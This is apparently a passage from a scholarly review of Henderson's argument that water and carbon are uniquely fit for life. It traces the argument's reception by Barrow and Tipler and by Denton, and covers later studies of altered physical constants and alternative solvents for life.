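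Barrow and Tipler placed Henderson in the history of design arguments using a distinction that the American philosopher L. E. Hicks had drawn in 1883. Teleological and eutaxiological arguments both start from order, but the first kind infers a purpose that the order serves, while the second infers a planned cause without saying what the plan is for. For example, someone can admire how the parts of a watch fit together without knowing that it tells the time. They thought Henderson was impressed by eutaxiological order, though he did not know the term.

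The label captures Henderson's interest in order without purpose, but otherwise fits him badly. Unlike Hicks's eutaxiological argument, his does not conclude that there is a planner. His evidence also concerned usefulness more than arrangement. He praised water's heat capacity because it steadies the temperature of seas and bodies. Barrow and Tipler themselves end their discussion by saying that he had made a powerful case that matter is a preparation for life "in a fundamentally teleological sense".

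Barrow and Tipler were clearer about the weakest step in Henderson's reasoning, the assumption that the favourable properties are independent. They called this "the bugbear of all Anthropic Principle arguments", since physicists may always discover a hidden connection. They credited Henderson with two replies. The first was that the laws of thermodynamics might be deduced from the laws of thought, but the particular properties of matter could not. The second was that Gibbs's phase rule assumes nothing about the properties of particular elements. Neither reply establishes independence. Properties that nobody can deduce in advance may still have a common cause, and because the phase rule holds whatever a substance's properties are, it cannot show whether water's heat capacity and surface tension are connected.

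The hydrogen bond connects the two, and Barrow and Tipler's chapter on biochemistry traces most of water's peculiarities to it. Among the compounds of hydrogen with the heavier elements in oxygen's group, such as sulphur, lighter molecules boil at lower temperatures. If water followed this trend, it would boil at about −100 °C instead of +100 °C. The two hydrogen atoms in a water molecule are at an angle of 104.5°, close to the 109.5° of a perfect tetrahedron, so in ice each molecule can bond to four neighbours with hardly any strain. This arrangement gives ordinary ice its open structure, since closely packed molecules would each have twelve neighbours. The forms of ice that exist only at high pressure are distorted and denser than water.

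The chapter also adds an advantage of water that Henderson did not know about. Oily molecules disturb the network of hydrogen bonds in water, and they disturb it less when they cluster, so water tends to push them together. This hydrophobic effect folds enzymes into their working shapes and assembles the membranes around cells. Ammonia is better than water at dissolving carbon compounds, which had looked like an advantage, but Barrow and Tipler count it as a weakness because a membrane made of fats is of little use in a liquid that dissolves fats. They add that ammonia has about a third of water's surface tension, absorbs about 40 per cent less heat when it evaporates, and is liquid over a range of only about 44 degrees at normal pressure. They proposed repeating in liquid ammonia the experiments in which cell-like membranes had formed spontaneously in water. They predicted that such structures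 would be much less likely to appear, but the experiment had not yet been done.

Water does not rank first for every property in their tables. Hydrogen cyanide and formamide have higher dielectric constants, and liquid selenium has a higher surface tension.

Barrow and Tipler could explain properties of carbon that Henderson had mostly only described. A bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 81.6 kilocalories per mole, almost the same as the 81.5 of a bond between carbon and oxygen. For silicon the figures are 42.5 and 89.3, so replacing a bond between silicon atoms with a bond to oxygen releases much more energy. Carbon also forms double bonds easily. In carbon dioxide, two double bonds use up the combining power of all three atoms, so the molecules stay separate and form a gas. Silicon does not form such bonds, so its oxide forms a continuous solid network, quartz. Their account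 of carbon dioxide otherwise follows Henderson's closely, but they add that the gas traps heat and warms the Earth's surface by tens of degrees.

Barrow and Tipler drew a stronger conclusion from this than Henderson had. They argued that any life that arises spontaneously and evolves to an advanced level must be based on water, carbon dioxide and the basic compounds of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Self-reproducing robots might use silicon and metal, but carbon-based life would have to build the first ones. They predicted that nothing as complex as a bacterium lives on Mars, on Venus or in its atmosphere, or in the atmospheres of Jupiter and the other giant planets. Finding life with a different chemistry in any of these places would refute their argument, but finding no life would support it only weakly, because a planet can be lifeless for many reasons.

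### Is Henderson a forerunner?

In their biochemistry chapter, Barrow and Tipler explain how water and carbon work and why organisms depend on them, but they mostly do not explain these properties by observer selection. Anyone who gives an anthropic explanation has to name a condition that life needs, identify an ensemble (a collection of places, times or universes) in which that condition varies, and allow for the fact that observers appear only where it holds. Dicke named carbon and shining stars as the condition, took the successive ages of the universe as the ensemble, and worked out in which of those ages a physicist could be alive.

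Planets are a simpler case. Suppose that 1 planet in 1,000 is temperate and that observers can arise only on temperate planets. Observers will then always find themselves on a temperate planet, and this needs no special explanation as long as there are enough planets. If only one planet existed, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being temperate, and any inhabitants would owe their existence to luck. With 1,000 independent planets, the chance that at least one is temperate is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is more than 99.99 per cent.

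The specific heat of water is the same on temperate, frozen and scorched planets, so selecting the planets that have observers cannot explain why water stores so much heat. Such selection can explain why we live on a planet with plenty of water, since the amount varies from one planet to another.

Henderson set aside the Earth's accidental features and based his case on the properties that all matter shares. Selection among planets explains the accidental features well, but it cannot explain properties that are the same on every planet. An anthropic explanation of a universal property requires many universes in which that property differs. In 1916 Henderson declined to consider other possible forms of matter, and Carter later denied that water's special properties depend on the values of the physical constants. Henderson supplied only one of the three parts of an anthropic explanation, the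 condition for life, and he treated it as a matter of degree.

The zoologist Homer Smith, whom Barrow and Tipler quote, thought no ensemble was necessary. He compared the fit between life and its surroundings to the fit between a whirlpool and the river bed that shapes it. But many river beds produce no whirlpool, so the comparison doesn't explain why our universe has a chemistry that allows organisms to form.

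Some writers nevertheless trace the principle back to Henderson. James N. Gardner, in *The Physical Constants as Biosignature* (2004), dates modern statements of the cosmological anthropic principle from the publication of *The Fitness of the Environment*. Barrow and Tipler seem to agree but make a narrower claim, calling Henderson's work the foundation for biochemistry only. In their account, the weak principle first reappeared in modern times in 1955, when the British cosmologist Gerald Whitrow argued that observers could exist only in three-dimensional space.

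Kragh is more sceptical about forerunners in general, and holds that one can find anticipations before 1960 only with "a considerable amount of hindsight". He discusses several candidates, including Alfred Russel Wallace and the astronomer James Jeans, but never names Henderson. The omission proves little, since Kragh was writing about physics and cosmology. However, two of his candidates fit the three-part description much better than Henderson does. In 1879 the British engineer Samuel Tolver Preston suggested that we may live in an unusually hot part of the universe, and that we must in any case be in a part "suited to the conditions of life". In 1895 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann argued that a large enough universe, even one that had mostly run down, would by chance contain some regions as orderly as ours. On Kragh's reading, we see such a region because we could not exist in the others.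 Both men identified a condition for life, held that it varied from place to place, and gave a reason why observers would find it satisfied. If a forerunner is someone who reasoned in this way, they have a better claim than Henderson. His claim to the biochemical evidence is stronger, although Whewell had listed many of water's advantages eighty years before him.

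## Since 1998: Michael Denton and the debate over biochemical fine-tuning

The Australian biochemist Michael Denton did more than anyone to revive Henderson's evidence, and he used it to argue for design, which Henderson had declined to do. In a note at the front of *Nature's Destiny* (1998), Denton wrote that he had not set out to make that argument, but that over successive drafts the laws of nature came to seem so well suited to life that the book became "in effect an essay in natural theology" in the tradition of the Bridgewater Treatises. In 2005 he wrote the essay *Henderson's "Fine-Tuning Argument": Time for Rediscovery*, and later a series of short books on fire, water, light, cells and the human body.

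Denton kept Henderson's case for water, carbon dioxide and carbon, and added properties that Henderson had passed over or could not have known about. One is water's viscosity, which is low enough for a heart to push blood through capillaries and for food and oxygen to spread quickly into cells. Denton argued that if water were much thinner, it would give the delicate structures inside cells too little protection. He also pointed to the weak bonds that hold proteins in shape, to metals such as iron and copper that help cells handle oxygen, and to sunlight. The Sun emits much of its energy in a narrow band of wavelengths that air and water let through, and light in that band has about the right energy to drive chemical reactions without tearing molecules apart.

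Henderson had called the universe biocentric and given humans no special place in it. Denton extends the argument from life to humans. Large, active animals use energy quickly, so they need oxygen and a circulating fluid to carry it. A species with technology also needs fire, which requires plenty of oxygen in the air, wood to burn, and an animal big enough to tend the flames safely. He concludes that nature suits beings with our biology in particular. But most of these conditions apply equally to eagles and horses, and a condition that many species share is poor evidence that nature aims at one of them. Only the argument about fire is specific to anything like a human, and it shows that the world allows fire-makers, not that it exists for them.

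A contributor to an online discussion, *Denton's argument for intelligent design by himself*, objected that this reasoning would make any universe look designed. A universe containing only radiation would also have exactly the laws it needed to produce that radiation. This is a good objection to a mere list of the ways in which humans depend on nature, but it is weaker against Henderson's comparisons, because he could show that most other liquids would do a particular job worse.

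ID the Future's *Michael Denton* (2012), an episode of the Discovery Institute's podcast, introduces Denton as a senior fellow of the institute's Center for Science and Culture. The institute promotes intelligent design, the view that some features of nature are best explained by an intelligent cause. It published *The Miracle of Man* (2022), the last book in Denton's series. Scambray, in *Nature, Fit for Man*, offered the book as an answer to Bertrand Russell's complaint that there was not enough evidence for God. Denton is sometimes more guarded. In *Children of Light*, as quoted by ID the Future, he writes that nature appears fine-tuned for beings like us "whatever the cause and whatever the ultimate explanation", which is closer to Henderson's position.

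His argument also fits awkwardly with his first book, *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis* (1986), which attacked the theory of evolution. Korthof (1998), in *From the impossibility of evolution to the inevitability of evolution*, points out that a universe fine-tuned for life implies biological as well as cosmic evolution.

### The Cambridge volume

Denton contributed a chapter on protein folds to *Fitness of the Cosmos for Life* (2008), a collection that John Barrow, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris and two colleagues edited in honour of Henderson's book. Cosmologists had discussed fine-tuning since the mid-1970s, and McMullin writes in his chapter, *Tuning fine-tuning*, that the volume aims to explore whether it extends to biochemistry and biology. A review by the Astrobiology Society singled out the chemist Albert Eschenmoser's chapter on why biochemists find fine-tuning harder to demonstrate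 than cosmologists do. A cosmologist can change a number in an equation and calculate the result, but a biochemist also has to work out what organisms could do with the altered molecules.

In the foreword, the chemist George Whitesides listed five attributes of life, one of which was that it occurs in water. He added that nobody knows whether all life needs water or only the life we know. Henderson had tried to avoid this difficulty by defining life without naming any substance. Gough (2026) finds the same difficulty throughout the later literature, where fine-tuning arguments are presented as neutral about what life is but generally assume a kind of complexity that only water and carbon provide.

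The John Templeton Foundation, which supports work on science and religion, also paid for a 2005 symposium beside Lake Como on Henderson's question. Philip Ball, who took part, recalls in Chemistry World that its subject was "counterfactual chemistry", the chemistry of worlds unlike ours. Most participants thought life on Earth had adapted to water, not the other way round.

### Could the chemistry have been different?

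Physicists usually test for fine-tuning by calculating what would happen if a constant of nature had a different value. The two constants that matter most for chemistry are the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which measures the strength of the electric force, and the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, about 1/1836. Trachenko (2023), in *Viscosity and diffusion in life processes and tuning of fundamental constants*, cites calculations in which changing the fine-structure constant by more than 4 per cent would leave stars making almost no carbon or oxygen. Carter contrasted this sensitivity with the useful properties of water, which are "not sensitive to the values of any physical coupling parameters". He attributed those properties to the way quantum mechanics works in three-dimensional space.

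Carter's claim follows from the equation that governs electrons in molecules. If the electrons move much more slowly than light and the nuclei are very heavy, the constants enter only through one unit of length and one unit of energy:

length = ħ²/(mₑe²)  energy = mₑe⁴/ħ²

Here mₑ and e are the electron's mass and charge. Doubling the electron's mass would make every bond half as long and twice as strong, but the bond angle in a water molecule would stay at 104.5°, and the relative strengths of different bonds would not change. In *QCD and Natural Philosophy*, the physicist Frank Wilczek called this a "zero-parameter theory" of the structure of molecules. Ice would melt at roughly 546 K instead of 273 K, so life would need a hotter planet.

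The theory is an approximation that would fail if the constants changed enough. Sandora (2017), in *Anthropics of Aluminum-26 Decay and Biological Homochirality*, reports that the electron's mass would have to change 20-fold, or the fine-structure constant 7-fold, to shift water's dipole moment by 10 per cent. The dipole moment is the separation of charge that makes water a good solvent for salts. The original calculation is by King, Siddiqi and colleagues (2010), in *Chemistry as a function of the fine-structure constant*. Their abstract gives the same sevenfold figure, but for the electron's mass it reports the effect of a hundredfold change on bond strength. Dergachev, Tran Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Extreme Variations of Fundamental Constants*, went further by reducing the speed of light, which raises the fine-structure constant in proportion.

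| Change | Calculated effect on water | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-structure constant × 7 | dipole at least 10% smaller; O–H bond about 6% weaker | King and colleagues |
| Electron–proton mass ratio × 100 | O–H bond about 9% stronger | King and colleagues |
| Fine-structure constant × 14 | angle shrinks to 90°; dipole 15% larger | Dergachev and colleagues |
| Fine-structure constant × 18 | molecule becomes straight, with no dipole | Dergachev and colleagues |

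A straight water molecule would dissolve salts poorly. But if the fine-structure constant were ten times larger, every element heavier than sulphur would be unstable, and a much smaller increase would stop stars from making carbon. The limit on the mass ratio is looser. According to *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (2019), by Fred Adams, the ratio must be small for solids and living cells to hold their structure. These results support Carter, and they make it hard to explain water's properties by observer selection, because water would be much the same in universes with moderately different constants.

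Burov and Tsvelik (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology*, turn this rigidity into a new argument. They count 28 kinds of bond among hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and estimate that life places about a hundred requirements on them. The only adjustable quantity is the ratio of temperature to bond energy. With one adjustable quantity and N requirements, the formula they use gives the chance that a typical set of laws would satisfy them all as

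P = 1/2ᴺ⁻¹

For N = 100, this is about 1 in 10³⁰. They conclude that the form of the laws, not just the constants, is very special.

This is Henderson's argument from chance with a formula added, and it has the same difficulty, because the formula treats the requirements as roughly independent, like separate coin tosses. Burov and Tsvelik reply that the requirements come from biology, so the laws do not guarantee them even if the bonds are related. They also think their conclusion would change only if evolution had reduced the effective number of requirements by more than a factor of ten, which they doubt. By their own figures, a smaller reduction might be enough. They accept that there are about a million ways to choose four elements from the periodic table. With 20 requirements, the chance that a set meets them all is about 1 in 524,000, so roughly two of the million sets would pass. Many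 of the sets contain rare or heavy elements, but the result still depends strongly on the effective number of requirements, which nobody has measured.

Sandora suggests one way biochemistry might be fine-tuned even though chemical bonds are not. Organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. Radioactive aluminium-26 in interstellar gas may have caused the initial imbalance, because the particles it emits have a preferred direction of spin and could destroy slightly more of one form than the other. The mechanism works only if the isotope's half-life is between about 10,000 years and 20 million years. The actual half-life is 717,000 years, but modest changes in particle masses could move it outside that range. The idea is speculative, since other explanations of the imbalance are possible.

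### Viscosity and altered water

Trachenko reaches a different conclusion from Carter by looking at how liquids flow. A liquid gets thinner as it warms, until it starts to behave like a gas and gets thicker again. Every liquid therefore has a minimum viscosity, and Trachenko derives it from the constants:

minimum viscosity ∝ (e⁶/ħ⁵) × √(mₚmₑ⁵)

where mₚ is the mass of the proton. Lowering ħ by 9 per cent raises the minimum by 1/0.91⁵, or about 1.6 times. That is as large as the whole normal range of human blood, from 3.5 to 5.5 centipoise. If the minimum were as high as the viscosity of tar, no liquid on any planet would flow easily, and moving somewhere hotter would not help. Diffusion would slow down too.

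A 9 per cent cut in ħ would also raise the fine-structure constant by 10 per cent, well past the 4 per cent limit for making carbon and oxygen. Trachenko therefore also considers changes that do not alter the fine-structure constant or the mass ratio. For example, doubling both the electron and proton masses would multiply the minimum viscosity by eight.

Carter and King's group are concerned mainly with shapes and relative sizes, while Trachenko compares viscosity in ordinary units with what present-day organisms can tolerate. In the doubled-mass example, atoms are half as wide and bonds twice as strong. The natural unit of viscosity is ħ divided by the cube of the atomic length. In that unit, the minimum viscosity depends only on the mass ratio, so it does not change. Organisms made of the smaller atoms might work as before, unless something outside chemistry, such as gravity or the temperature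 of planets, did not change to match.

Trachenko anticipates part of this objection, that life might just run in slow motion. He replies that thicker liquids slow some reactions more than others and can make blood or protein solutions clot abruptly. These effects are real, but their thresholds would probably shift with the size of atoms too. Trachenko leaves it to biologists to find out how much viscosity life can tolerate, so there is not yet a range of constants to compare with the range for stars.

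Chaplin's *Water's Hydrogen Bond Strength* (2007) makes a stronger case that water is finely balanced. He calculates that water would not be liquid at the Earth's average temperature if its hydrogen bonds were 7 per cent stronger or 29 per cent weaker, and that bonds only 2 per cent weaker would remove the density maximum near 4 °C. But the limits for liquid water depend largely on the Earth's temperature. If water's melting and boiling points simply rose and fell in proportion to bond strength, the limits at 15 °C would be about 5 per cent stronger and 23 per cent weaker, not far from his. Chaplin himself says in summary that slightly weaker bonds would mean life at lower temperatures and slightly stronger ones life at higher temperatures. He also changes the hydrogen bond while leaving other bonds alone, whereas any small change in the physical constants would affect other bonds too.

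Computer simulations can separate properties that go together in real molecules. In *Hydrogen Bonds and Liquid Water*, Lynden-Bell (2009) describes how she, Pablo Debenedetti and others altered a standard model of the water molecule, a sphere carrying three electric charges. In one set of liquids, they strengthened the general attraction between molecules so that hydrogen bonds mattered less. In the other, they reduced the molecule's bond angle from 109.5° to 90° or 60°, which kept the hydrogen bonds strong but broke up their three-dimensional network.

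As the hydrogen bonds weakened, the unusual behaviour of water's density shrank and then disappeared, as one would expect from Henderson's favourite example. Other properties did not get worse. The dielectric constant rose slightly with weaker hydrogen bonds and enormously in the most bent molecules, and liquids with weaker hydrogen bonds had a higher surface tension than water. Water dissolves small oily molecules poorly mainly because its own molecules are small. These liquids do not exist, and nobody knows whether anything could live in them, but they show that the hydrogen bond explains some of water's peculiarities better than others.

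### Is water the best solvent for life?

Henderson also claimed that water was not seriously inferior in any of the properties he had examined. Water's reactions with biological molecules are the clearest evidence against him. Each link between amino acids in a protein, like each link in a DNA or RNA chain, releases a molecule of water when it forms, so these chains tend to fall apart in water. Water also slowly converts cytosine, one of the four bases of DNA, into uracil. A human cell repairs roughly a hundred such changes a day, along with thousands of places where water has cut off a base. Henderson had counted hydrolysis, the splitting of molecules by water, as an advantage for digestion, but it also destroys molecules the cell still needs. The first organisms had no repair enzymes, which makes this damage a particular problem for theories that life began in water.

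In *Is There a Common Chemical Model for Life in the Universe?* (2004), Steven Benner, Alonso Ricardo and Matthew Carrigan argued that life's only strict requirements may be usable energy and temperatures at which chemical bonds can hold. Chemists often make organic compounds in other solvents because water interferes. Liquid methane and ethane, which form lakes on Saturn's moon Titan, would not break molecular chains by hydrolysis. But those lakes are at about −180 °C, where most reactions are extremely slow and few large molecules dissolve. Henderson had made a similar point in favour of water's high freezing point.

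William Bains, Janusz Petkowski and Sara Seager compared possible solvents more systematically in *Alternative Solvents for Life* (2024). They asked whether each liquid is likely to occur on planets, whether it dissolves some substances and not others, whether dissolved molecules survive in it, and whether it can take a useful part in reactions. Only solvents that readily donate hydrogen ions met all their chemical requirements. Of these, only water and concentrated sulphuric acid seemed likely to be abundant on rocky planets. They also thought liquid carbon dioxide worth investigating. The result supports Henderson's doubt that any planet has large quantities of liquid ammonia. However, he had thought ammonia the only rival to water worth considering, and he never examined sulphuric acid.

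Seager and her colleagues have since tested sulphuric acid in the laboratory because droplets of it make up the clouds of Venus. They found that the bases of DNA and most of the amino acids in proteins survive in it, but sugars do not, so a genetic molecule there would need a different backbone from DNA's. In 2025 members of the same group reported that sulphuric acid and nitrogen-containing organic compounds can combine into salts that stay liquid at up to about 180 °C and at very low pressures. Such liquids might persist on planets that are too warm, or whose atmospheres are too thin, for liquid water. The experiments show that some of life's ingredients can last in these liquids, but they have not shown that a metabolism could work there.

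Those who hold that water is uniquely suited to life reply that it does more than dissolve things. Chaplin points out that water helps determine the shapes of proteins and DNA, splits into ions, and passes hydrogen ions easily between molecules. Barrow and Tipler had made a similar argument from the way water causes membranes to assemble. No other known liquid does all of this for the molecules found in terrestrial cells. But those molecules evolved in water, so the reply is stronger when it concerns needs that life in any solvent would have, such as keeping a cell's contents separate from its surroundings.

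Sandora adds that the chemistry a planet favours depends on its temperature, its pressure and the substances present. In Henderson's day, people thought Venus and Mars were fairly similar to the Earth, so they could reasonably expect much the same conditions on other planets. Spacecraft have since found a surface hot enough to melt lead on Venus, a thin, cold atmosphere on Mars, and lakes of hydrocarbons on Titan. Sandora suspects that even a universe with substantially different chemistry would contain some environment as complex as the Earth's. That is a reason not to assume that such universes are lifeless, but complex reactions alone do not make an organism, and no one has confirmed life in another solvent on the planets and moons explored so far.
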